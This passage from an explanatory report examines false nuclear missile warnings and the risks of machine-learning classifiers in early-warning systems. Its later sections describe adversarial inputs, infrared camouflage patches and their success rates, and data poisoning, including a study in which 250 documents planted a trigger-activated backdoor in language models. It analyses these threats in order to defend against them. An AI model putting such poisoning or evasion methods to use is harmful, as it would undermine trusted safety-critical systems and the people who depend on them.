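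Software could have helped by comparing the display with the raw sensor data and flagging the mismatch. But an ordinary rule could do that too, and the officers needed only about a minute to do it themselves. Machine learning gives engineers a new reason to run simulated attacks through warning computers, which could make this kind of accident more likely unless they keep test equipment separate from the live system.

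### Twos instead of zeros

A communications fault caused the 1980 alarms. NORAD constantly sent a filler message to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. According to Hart and Goldwater, a faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, is the main source for the missile counts. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from the National Security Archive, shows which centres had clear screens.

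| Time | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | None | 9,000 missiles, about as briefly |
| 3 June, at the start | 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | None | None |
| 3 June, after 6 minutes | 2,020 land-based missiles | None | None |
| 3 June, after 12 minutes | Not recorded | 200 submarine missiles | None |
| 6 June | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

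Officers took no alert action on 28 May. On 3 June, less than two minutes after the first false reading, the Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Later that night, a display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different figures. NORAD's warning screen never showed the false attack, because its data arrived by a different route. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which the senators describe as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as part of the response.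 The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

NORAD then ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June the false warnings returned. Engineers had changed the software to recognise a repeat, but it did not identify the new error immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers ended this alarm without a threat assessment conference.

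The explanation has some gaps. Random 2s explain counts of 200 and 2,020 but not 6 or 9,000. According to the National Security Archive, Brown also told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

A classifier at the sensors would not have helped, because the error entered after the analysis. Software at the receiving end could have flagged the jumping counts, but ordinary engineering could have done the same. NORAD added error-checking codes and a display of what it was sending, and it changed the filler message so that it no longer looked like an attack. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds.

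A language model that summarised the messages could have made the problem worse. Wild changes in the numbers helped convince officers that the data were false, and a fluent summary such as "a large attack of uncertain size" would have hidden those changes.

### A real rocket with a harmless purpose

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. A Russian early-warning radar detected the rocket correctly, but its speed and path resembled those of an American submarine-launched missile. Russian officers feared that a single warhead might explode at high altitude and blind their radars before a larger attack.

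By the usual account, the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch switched on automatically. Submarine commanders received orders to prepare for combat. Establishing that the rocket was heading away from Russia took about eight of the roughly ten minutes available for a decision. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the Russian foreign ministry had not passed the notice to the military.

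The Americans had faced a milder version of this problem in March 1980. The projected impact area of Soviet submarine missiles launched in a training exercise included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive. The threat assessment conference ended five minutes later, when officers established that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

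A classifier that labelled the Norwegian rocket a "missile" would have been nearly correct but useless. One trained on many research rockets might have distinguished it from a submarine missile, but this rocket was large and unusual. Calculating the flight path faster might have shortened the alarm, though conventional software handles that physics well.

Software that matched launch notices with radar tracks could have prevented the alarm, and a language model might help to read notices in many languages and formats. But the software would still have needed the notice that the foreign ministry failed to forward. Without that notice, a model that combined data from several sources might have made an attack seem more likely by linking the radar track to intelligence about American submarines.

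### Did human judgement save the day?

American officials concluded from their own false alarms that people could catch the computers' mistakes. Brown told Carter that the system put human judgement in a position to override computer errors. Hart and Goldwater found that the machines had produced false information in June 1980 and "the human part correctly evaluated it". Petrov's decision is the strongest example of such judgement, because he had a warning from the satellites and no direct way to check it. He relied on what he knew about how a country would begin a nuclear war and how far to trust a new machine, knowledge that a classifier trained only on infrared signals does not have.

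Stanislav Petrov's reasoning was less dependable than its success suggests. He judged in 1983 that five missiles were too few for an attack, but in 1995 Russian officers thought a single missile might be the start of a surprise strike. Whether a warning seems plausible depends on the kind of attack an officer has learned to expect. An officer who expected an attack to begin with a small strike to destroy the radars might have passed on the 1983 warning as genuine.

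Officers could dismiss the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because raw data from satellites and radars reached them separately from NORAD's processed results. They mostly had to judge whether to believe the sensors over the computer. This separate path to the raw data probably did more than any other feature of the old system to stop the alarms, and a fusion model that showed officers only a single score would remove it.

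People also made several of the incidents worse. In 1995 officials failed to pass on a launch notice. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pacific Command's aircraft took off on 3 June 1980 after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Three days later bomber crews started their engines again because of a fault that NORAD was trying to reproduce. Part of this was policy. In a memo of 13 June 1980, released by the National Security Archive, Brown explained that the bombers' alert status had to rise on any missile warning, however unlikely. The procedure deliberately excluded judgement, because commanders could reverse the step and bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape.

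### The night call to Brzezinski

One of the least certain stories from these years is also among the most repeated. It comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA. In his version, William Odom, a military assistant, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Odom called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom rang again and told him that no other system had picked up any launches.

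When the National Security Archive published its collection in 2012, it dated these calls to 9 November 1979. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, dates them to 3 June 1980.

The June date fits better in several ways. That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, and the counts jumped from hundreds to thousands. Odom also monitored the conference call that night, according to a quotation from him in a National Security Archive headline. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November date.

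Odom had certainly taken a similar call on another night. At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon told him that a submarine missile was about to land off Oregon. His memo, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), records that one of three West Coast radars had indicated the launch "with high confidence". The radar had actually picked up the decaying rocket body. Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Gates or Brzezinski may have merged memories of different nights, so the story is weak evidence of how close Carter came to deciding whether to launch.

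### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come at all close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, Huessy uses their report against critics who argue that land-based missiles are dangerous because leaders might fire them on a false warning. Those who doubt that false warnings nearly caused war have good evidence in the American cases, where the sensors detected no attack, officers doubted the data early, and no missile attack conference took place.

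Critics reply that the circumstances were lucky. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome might have been worse if the false warning had come during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s, so such a coincidence was possible. The satellites would then have detected a real launch while the screens showed a false attack, and operators could no longer have relied on the lack of satellite detections to identify the error.

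Officials were more worried in private than their public assurances implied. Brown wrote to Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and added, "I consider the situation to be very serious". In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged that the White House set up an outside commission because the military "cannot be left to review the problems alone".

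Both sides can be right about 1980, because a false warning can be many steps from a launch even if some of the safeguards in between would fail in a crisis. The Soviet and Russian cases look more dangerous. In 1983 relations with Washington were very poor, the false signal came from the satellites, and the radars could not detect anything beyond the horizon. Blair, whose launch timeline underlies the American sequence given earlier, called the 1983 alarm the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war. The 1995 alarm apparently went further, reaching the president, but it came in calmer times and the rocket's path showed that it was not an attack. Much of the detail for both cases comes from later recollections and press accounts, which are harder to check than the declassified American memos.

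### What five cases can show about frequency

The five cases show that each kind of failure can happen in a working system, but not how often. Writers remember them because they were dramatic and because records or witnesses became public. The alarm of 28 May 1980 was not publicly known until the National Security Archive released documents on it in 2012. In June 1978 a computer mistake in a radar system led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference. Odom (1978) reported it to Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item*, but few histories mention it. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers and communications before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate two or three a year. There is no comparable public count for the Soviet Union, Russia or China.

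The known cases also exclude the most important outcome, because a false warning that led to a full nuclear war would probably have left nobody to record it. In every case available for study, something prevented that war, so a perfect record of safeguards among these cases is partly a result of selection.

Even the good American figures do not give a single rate. In the eighteen months to June 1980, there were about seven missile display conferences a day, but only about eight a month concerned possible threats to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in the whole period and no missile attack conferences. The alarms of 28 May, 3 June and 6 June shared one fault, so an analyst could count them as three events or as one. Any accident rate drawn from these cases depends on which events are counted and how, and assumes that today's sensors, software and crews fail as often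 as those of 1980 did.

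## Unfamiliar inputs and scarce training data

Only a few serious false warnings are on record, and no sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear attack. A model that sorts warning data therefore has to learn to detect such an attack without real examples. Higgins (2025) warns in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that this lack of real data could cause AI to fail in a real conflict.

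Developers have some real examples to train on, because satellites and radars observe missile tests and space launches and detect many harmless events. But a country may test a new missile only a few times, usually one at a time and from a known range. In a large attack, many missiles would rise together, some from places where no sensor has ever observed a launch. Sensors also change, and a new satellite may record the same plume with different brightness and noise, so examples from its predecessor no longer quite match.

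Simulated data fills gaps in real training data. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes simulators as the only workable source of enough radar images of military vehicles to train a model. A vehicle's appearance depends on the viewing angle, the radar, the surroundings and even whether a door is open, and nobody can measure every combination. Missiles pose a similar problem, made harder because an enemy keeps the details of their engines secret.

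Most public experiments on these problems use faint infrared targets or radar images of ground vehicles. A missile plume is much brighter, and a warning system follows it through many successive images, which gives a classifier more information. The error rates below are therefore poor estimates for missile warning. The same kinds of failure are more likely to occur there, because they come from how the models learn.

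### How a classifier learns a signature

A distant missile appears in an infrared satellite's images as a small bright spot. Software first turns the spot's track into numbers, such as its peak brightness, how quickly it brightened, how long it has lasted and how it moves. For a radar, the numbers might be the strength of the echo and the object's speed and altitude. Some neural networks skip this step and work from the raw image.

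The network multiplies its input numbers by weights and adds up the results, usually in several layers, until it has one total for "missile" and one for "harmless". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until a boundary separates most missiles from most harmless objects.

A standard formula then turns the two totals into a score:

P(missile) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(h − m))

Here m is the total for "missile", h is the total for "harmless" and e is about 2.718. The score is 98% if m exceeds h by 4, and 99.97% if m exceeds h by 8.

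The formula has no term for how closely the object resembles anything in the training data. Suppose a network has learned from plumes and sunlit clouds that brighter, longer-lasting spots are missiles. A gas explosion brighter than any plume in the training data could then score higher than a real missile. The probabilities of "missile" and "harmless" must add up to 100%, so the network cannot output "neither".

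*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured the effect of such a forced choice with radar images of forty types of civilian vehicle. In one test, the network had training images of most types from the test angle, but for a few types its nearest images were 45° away. It identified those few types correctly only 9% of the time and assigned most of their images to types it knew from the test angle. When no type had training images from the test angle, it identified the same few types correctly 22% of the time. A warning classifier might likewise mistake a new missile for a familiar object it had seen under similar conditions. If that object was harmless, the system would miss the attack.

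### When conditions change

Distribution shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, is common outside the military. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines. Replacing a warning satellite could have the same effect. If the new satellite were more sensitive, sunlit clouds might look as bright as missile plumes did in the old data, and false alarms would rise. If a new missile's engine burned out sooner than those in the training data, the model would tend to miss attacks.

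Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, tested infrared detectors on unfamiliar images. They trained each detector on two of three public collections, which total 2,754 images, and tested it on the third. SCTransNet, a recent detector, found 95% of the targets in one unfamiliar collection, but only 77% and 82% in the other two. It also wrongly marked 86 pixels per million as targets in the collection where it found 82%.

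*Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) gives a rough comparison. In that study, SCTransNet found 94% of the targets with 15 false pixels per million after training on data that included images from this last collection. When the images were unfamiliar, it missed about three times as many targets and produced more than five times as many false pixels. Changing the reporting threshold could not reduce both kinds of error at once. The unfamiliar images explain only part of the gap, because the two studies trained the detector differently.

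Even a change of viewing angle can make a classifier much less accurate. Shaya trained networks on radar images from a single downward angle, and they were right 83–89% of the time at that angle. Their average accuracy fell to 58% when the test angle differed by 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of training images over two or three angles did not help. These networks had to tell forty similar vehicles apart, which is harder than telling a missile from a cloud. But a classifier trained on a missile observed from only a few directions may still fail to recognise it from others.

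### Learning the wrong cue

A classifier can do well in tests by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the label in the training data, a problem called shortcut learning. For example, if nearly all the recorded launches came from a few test ranges, a classifier might learn to recognise the terrain around them. It would then tend to miss a launch from a forest road, and it might report a fuel fire at a test range as a missile. In a surprise attack from unfamiliar places, the missed launch would be the greater danger.

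Shaya tested for shortcuts by hiding parts of the images. On MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, a network was right 73% of the time with the vehicle blanked out and only a thin frame of background left. Guessing would have been right 10% of the time. The next test used the forty civilian types, where guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. For this test, a network was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones.

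| What the network saw | Accuracy on scenes used in training | Accuracy on new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes when the background was removed, so what it had learned about backgrounds was causing errors. Most of the drop in accuracy remained even when the images showed only the vehicle, so reliance on backgrounds explains just part of the failure. Ordinary testing would have revealed neither problem, because the network's accuracy on familiar scenes was almost 97%.

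Specialists have long known about the shortcut in MSTAR. Shaya cites warnings about it from 2004 and 2005, and *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) notes that testing normally doesn't reveal the problem because the backgrounds in the test set resemble those in the training set. Developers of warning software could hide parts of their own data in the same way to look for shortcuts. But they would have to think of the right part to hide, and a shortcut in a missile track might be something less obvious than terrain, such as the time of day.

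When labelled examples are scarce, developers can first train a network on many unlabelled images by hiding parts of each image and having the network fill them in. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) reports competitive results with this method for finding fires from a satellite, where burning pixels are extremely rare. But Shaya found that a model first trained this way on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background more than one first trained on ordinary photographs. When the vehicle was hidden, the radar-trained model was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the other. The extra training may have taught it more about terrain than about vehicles, although Shaya did not test that explanation.

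### The gap between simulation and reality

When a model is trained on simulated data, its inputs differ from its training data as soon as it enters service. It will tend to miss real missiles if the simulated ones burned brighter or longer, and to raise false alarms if the simulated background had less clutter than the real one.

Researchers at US Navy and Air Force laboratories measured the gap between simulated and real data using paired radar images of ten vehicles (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*). Networks trained only on the simulated images were 11–26% accurate on real ones, when guessing would give 10%. Adding heavy random noise to the simulated images during training raised accuracy to 73–92%. The noise made the images less realistic, but it probably stopped the networks from relying on fine details the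 simulator got wrong.

This is a large improvement. However, Rainey and colleagues chose the amount of noise by checking which level worked best on the real images, and developers of a missile warning system could not make that check for a nuclear attack.

The result also depended on luck. The researchers trained fifty networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On 114 real images from a steeper angle, the networks' accuracy ranged from about 11% to 96%. A developer who trained only one network and happened to get a good one might credit the method rather than luck.

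Even these pairs of images make simulation look better than it is. Camus and colleagues note that the people who made them used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles to match the two sets closely. An earlier paper, *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), made the test slightly harder by moving the vehicles off centre and adding variants of two types, and the best accuracy fell from 91% to 49%. An adversary's newest missile would be much harder to simulate accurately than a tank that engineers could inspect.

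### Confidence that no longer fits

Poor calibration is a fault in a classifier's confidence score, not in the label it assigns. A classifier that is right 60% of the time can still be useful if it reports 60% confidence. Shaya's network was right 23% of the time on new scenes, so to be well calibrated it would have needed to report an average confidence of about 23%, compared with 97% on familiar scenes. Ordinary training doesn't make confidence fall by the right amount, because the training data doesn't include the new scenes.

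How far confidence would fall on this kind of data is an open question. Rainey, Fu, Camus and their colleagues all measured how often their models were right but did not compare that with the models' confidence scores. This gap matters for early warning, where officers have to report a level of confidence within minutes.

Part of the problem is that real missiles are rare. Suppose developers calibrate a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless tracks. Among tracks that score 0.9 in that calibration data, there are nine missiles for every harmless object. At the Space Force's ratio of about 1,200 false events to each real one, tracks with that score would include nine missiles for every 1,200 harmless objects, so fewer than 1% of them would be missiles. An officer who read the score as a 90% chance of a missile would believe many false alarms.

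Developers can correct the scores if they know how common real missiles are. But a correction based on peacetime would make the scores too low during an attack, when missiles are suddenly common, and the classifier could then hide real tracks.

### Several objects in one spot

The last problem can arise even when nothing has changed since training. A telescope blurs each point of light into a small disc. If two objects are close enough, their discs merge and the sensor records one spot. The smallest angle a telescope can separate is roughly 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the width of its aperture. For example, a telescope 30 centimetres wide that observes infrared light of 3 micrometres from 36,000 kilometres away could not separate objects less than about 440 metres apart. Warheads and decoys that have just left the same missile would be much closer together than that.

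*DISTA-Net++* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a silent failure, because the system treats a group of threats as one object and nothing alerts the operator. Software that tries to separate the objects can also split one object into several. Merging tends to make an attack look smaller or hide part of it, while splitting makes a false alarm look larger. The count can affect whether officers believe a warning. In 1983, Petrov doubted the warning he received partly because it showed so few missiles.

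People cannot label real images of merged spots, because the images do not contain enough information to show how many objects are present. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated 100,000 images with one to five objects each, some separated by only about half the distance that the optics can resolve. They report that their network improved the accuracy of the count by 63% over earlier methods and used a sixth of the computation. The physics of blurring is well understood, so simulating it is more trustworthy than simulating an unknown engine. But the test images came from the same simulation as the training images, so the result does not show how the network would perform on a real sensor.

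Observing closely spaced objects over time may help, because they often drift apart. *SeqCSIST* (2025), which links the problem to early warning, uses sequences of images instead of single ones. But an officer might have to wait for the objects to separate, and the Pentagon's 2026 call for fusion software specifies high-confidence alerts about such objects within seconds.

### Physics checks and varied simulations

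A ballistic missile accelerates while its engine burns and then follows an arc that can be calculated from the laws of motion. Software can check for this pattern without training data, and a reflection from a cloud should fail the check even if a classifier labels it a missile.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Fu and colleagues' comparison, which included six older detectors. These use rules written by engineers, such as how much a small spot stands out from its surroundings. They don't learn from training images, so they can't fail because a new image differs from those images. They still made many errors. On the collection where SCTransNet found 82% of the targets, all six found fewer, and five also marked more false pixels than SCTransNet did.

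Checking a flight path is a stronger test than looking for a bright spot, so these results probably understate how well physics-based checks can work. But a flight-path check can only rule out objects that do not move like missiles, so it would not have ruled out the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. It could also reject a real missile that manoeuvred or accelerated faster than the engineers had thought possible, and the system would then miss an attack.

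Another response is to vary the simulations so widely that real images fall within their range. Camus and colleagues randomly changed the resolution, background, noise and position of the vehicle, and removed some of its brightest points. They also used two simulators that calculate radar reflections in different ways. Models trained on one simulator were 80.58% accurate on real images, compared with 86.35% for models trained on the other and 87.91% for models trained on both. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet and did not adjust them to fit the test, which makes the result more realistic than most.

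Using both simulators improved on the better one alone by only 1.6 percentage points, and the final models still labelled 20% of T-72 tanks as the similar T-62. Both simulators used the same 3D models of the vehicles. If intelligence about a missile's engine were wrong, simulators that shared the mistake would reproduce it however much the developers varied weather and noise.

During training, Fu and colleagues altered the patterns that differed most between image collections, so that the network would depend on them less. On average across the three unfamiliar collections, their version of SCTransNet found 91% of the targets, up from 85%, and cut false pixels from 56 to 25 per million. This is good evidence that engineers can reduce the effects of shift, though the detector still missed nearly one target in ten.

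### Retraining on new data

Developers can also update a model as conditions change. Crews see thousands of events a month, so after a new satellite enters service they could soon collect examples of how clouds, fires and reflections appear in its data. Updating the model with these examples should help most with false alarms. It does much less to prevent missed attacks, because the examples include no attacks.

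Updating a model with a few examples can help it adapt to new conditions. *SPARC* (2026), a study of software that finds faulty products in factories, refitted seven detectors with eight images of normal products from a new batch. All seven improved on average across the data sets where conditions had changed. They were still better at detecting faulty products when up to three of the eight "normal" images actually showed faults, although it took fewer mislabelled images to make them worse at locating the faults. Factory images are very different from missile tracks, but warning crews would also risk mislabelling their data. If they recorded a rare missile test as a harmless event, retraining could teach the model to ignore the next one.

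Adding data does not reliably help either. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* found that merging image collections did not effectively improve detection unless developers first reduced the differences between them. Retraining also produces a new model with new weaknesses. The wide spread among Rainey's fifty networks suggests that one version's test results may be a poor guide to the next version's performance, so each update must be tested separately.

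### Abstaining when an input looks unfamiliar

Since a classifier has no "neither" option, engineers can add a second program to estimate whether its output is reliable. Rainey and colleagues tested a common method. Their network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, which the second program treats as the coordinates of a point. The program measures the distance from a new image to the nearest training example and flags the image as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a limit. The researchers set the limit so that the program would flag about 1% of images like those in the training data.

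The detector flagged every image of random noise and every photograph of a household object as unfamiliar. It was much less useful on radar images of the right vehicles. In the results for four of the fifty networks, it flagged 48–92% of the simulated images without added noise, although the networks labelled 91–99% of them correctly. It flagged only 16–32% of the real images from familiar angles. Among the real images it accepted as familiar, these networks still mislabelled 8–24%.

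Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity does not reliably indicate whether a model will be right. Their figures suggest it is still somewhat useful, since on those real images the networks were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate when the program raised a flag. A flag could reasonably prompt an officer to look more closely, but it would be unsafe to discard every flagged track or trust all the others.

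Abstaining also works best when someone has time to investigate. A hospital can send an unclear scan to a specialist and wait a day. According to Higgins, the time to decide whether to retaliate may be less than twenty minutes. Blair writes that American officers must report their confidence within about four minutes of launch, before any radar can check the satellite data. If the system abstains two minutes after launch, an officer has about two minutes left to judge the same infrared data.

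When the system labels an event "unfamiliar", the officer still has to report no, medium or high confidence. If officers treated "unfamiliar" as no confidence, they could miss an attack by a new type of missile, but if they treated it as medium confidence, every strange but harmless event could start a conference with the president.

Abstentions would also tend to come together, because a new missile type or an unexpected sensor fault would affect many tracks within the same few minutes. If the model abstained on 30% of the tracks in a 200-missile attack, officers would have sixty to examine by hand. The software could at least keep those tracks on the screen with their raw data and a note that the model could not classify them. Officers would need enough practice without the model to judge those tracks themselves.

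## Deliberate deception of sensors and models

A classifier may mislabel a missile because its training data contained nothing like it, or because an opponent deliberately caused the error. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI is dangerous even without malice, because it could speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN story, describes an error that apparently involved no deception. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and American forces prepared to board the ship.

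Deception differs from accidental error because the opponent chooses which error occurs and when. Suppose a classifier accidentally misses one missile in 1,000. If 200 missiles are launched at once and the errors are independent, it has an 82% chance of detecting them all. But an opponent who discovered what caused the miss could try to give all 200 missiles the same feature. Error rates from ordinary tests are therefore a poor guide to performance against an opponent who looks for failures.

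An opponent has four main ways to cause such an error. The access, aims and motives in the table are inferences, because no public record describes a successful attack of this kind on a nuclear warning system.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Likelier aim | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys and altered signatures | Control of its own missiles and some knowledge of the sensor | Missed or misjudged attack | A state planning a first strike, or hiding its forces from one |
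| Adversarial inputs | The same, plus the model or a close copy | Missed attack | The same states |
| Poisoned data or a compromised supplier | A way into the training data, the contractor or the software | Missed attack | A state with a capable intelligence service |
| False material in open sources | An internet account | False alarm, or a belief that an attack is coming | States, third parties and hoaxers |

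### Misleading the sensor and misleading the model

An attacker can deceive sensors with decoys, which produce a real signal from the wrong object, or by altering a weapon's signature so that it looks like something else. Missile builders have long used decoys against missile defences, which must distinguish them from warheads. Decoys are less useful against early warning, because they make an attack look larger. An attacker who wants surprise has to disguise the launch itself, which is hard because an intercontinental rocket must burn a lot of fuel in view of early-warning satellites.

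Strategic warning is easier to mislead. A country can build dummy launchers or hide real ones from radar satellites. It has a defensive reason to do so, since an enemy cannot easily destroy launchers it cannot find. The same concealment would hide preparations for an attack.

An adversarial input exploits the model instead of the sensor. A classifier's score depends on the gap between its totals for "missile" and "harmless". An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how changing each input number would affect that gap, and then change every number slightly to push the gap in the desired direction. If an image has 1,000 pixels and each change shifts the gap by 0.008, the combined shift is 8. That is enough to lower a score from 98% to 2%, although a person might notice no difference in the image.

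In practice, an attacker cannot edit the satellite's pixels and has to alter the object it observes. The attacker may also lack access to the model. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (2023) describes earlier attacks that required full knowledge of the model as effective but impractical, and presents one that does not require it. Attacks without this knowledge usually involve trying many inputs and observing the model's outputs, which the operators of a warning system would not let an outsider do.

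An attacker also has fewer ways to alter a missile track than to alter an image. The Space Force's experimental filter compares dozens of features of each track, far fewer than the pixels in an image, and the laws of motion limit how much an attacker can change many of them.

### Physical tests on infrared detectors

In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) report what they say was the first physical test on an infrared detector. They filmed people carrying a board of small bulbs that cost less than five dollars. The board reduced the detector's average precision, a measure that combines missed people and false detections, by 34%. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 15%, so more than two-fifths of the effect came from covering part of the person.

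*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, tested patches that change the apparent temperature of parts of a person's body. The researchers mostly filmed people from two to eight metres away. The table shows how often each fixed patch hid the person from the detector.

| Patch designed for | Indoors | Open country | City |
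|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Open country | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| City | 94% | 69% | 80% |

A patch designed for the wrong background could lose most of its effect, so an attacker has to predict both the scene and the model. Chen and colleagues also built a panel that switches between patterns electrically. In their abstract, they report success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the panel itself reached only 82% in open country and 56% in the city.

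The choice of detector mattered just as much. One pattern, added digitally to recorded images, succeeded 81% of the time against the detector the researchers had mainly worked with, but its success rate ranged from 24% to 86% across seven detectors. An attacker who did not know which detector a military used could not be confident that the pattern would work.

The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in missile warning. The researchers had access to the detector, the camera was close, and each person filled many pixels. A distant missile would appear as a single bright spot, so any pattern on it would be lost. Chen and colleagues note that fine patterns blur at long range on thermal cameras. They also designed their patches for infrared light of 8 to 14 micrometres, while warning satellites detect hot plumes at shorter wavelengths. The tests show that a physical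 object can fool a trained infrared detector, but their success rates can't be applied to warning satellites.

### Simulated attacks on radar images

The evidence for radar is weaker still. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated four reflectors on and around a vehicle. It assumed that the attacker had full access to the classifier but did not know the angle from which the radar would observe the scene. The reflectors fooled one well-known classifier 69.1% of the time. According to the paper, nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on this type of radar system. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes a method that resembles electronic jamming, but claims only that the method has potential for physical use.

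These classifiers recognise objects in radar pictures of the Earth's surface. Fooling one might hide a mobile missile launcher from an intelligence analyst, which would affect strategic warning, but it would not hide a missile in flight from the large ground radars that confirm an attack.

### Poisoned training data and compromised suppliers

Data poisoning means adding misleading examples to a model's training data. One form creates a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Testers who do not know the trigger are unlikely to find it, and the model can pass every ordinary test.

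Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how few poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed immediately by random words. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

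The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest models would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

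Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt an existing model to a particular task. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This result may matter more to armed forces, which are more likely to adapt an existing language model than to train one from scratch.

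The experiments fall well short of an attack on a guarded system. Gibberish is easy to notice, and a backdoor that made a model subtly play down signs of an attack might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The attacker must also get the documents into the training data, which is feasible on the public web but much harder with a classified collection of missile tracks.

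A country could in principle corrupt a rival's training data without breaking into any computer, by varying its missile tests so that the rival's classifier learns the wrong pattern. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), a report for American nuclear security officials, warns of a related attack that corrupts a model by manipulating the quantity and grouping of clean data. But no public evidence shows that any country has used missile tests this way. Tests are expensive, and the country could not check whether the deception had worked.

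Compromising a supplier is a more direct route, because a contractor may hold the data, the software and the means of updating it. The attacks Sample and Eggers list include tampering with a model during download and planting a hidden trigger in an algorithm. They note that researchers have demonstrated every attack on the list in academic settings, but that not all would work in operation. They rate none as a greater concern than standard cyber risks. That judgement dates from 2020, when far fewer organisations depended on large models trained by outside companies.

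### Deepfakes and the expectation of attack

A deepfake is a convincing fake video, image or recording, usually made with AI. Deepfakes require less access than any other method in this section. Byman, Gao and colleagues argue in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any participant in a conflict can now produce realistic fakes of an opponent's political and military leaders. The Lowy Institute describes an attempt to get information from officials by imitating the voice of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state.

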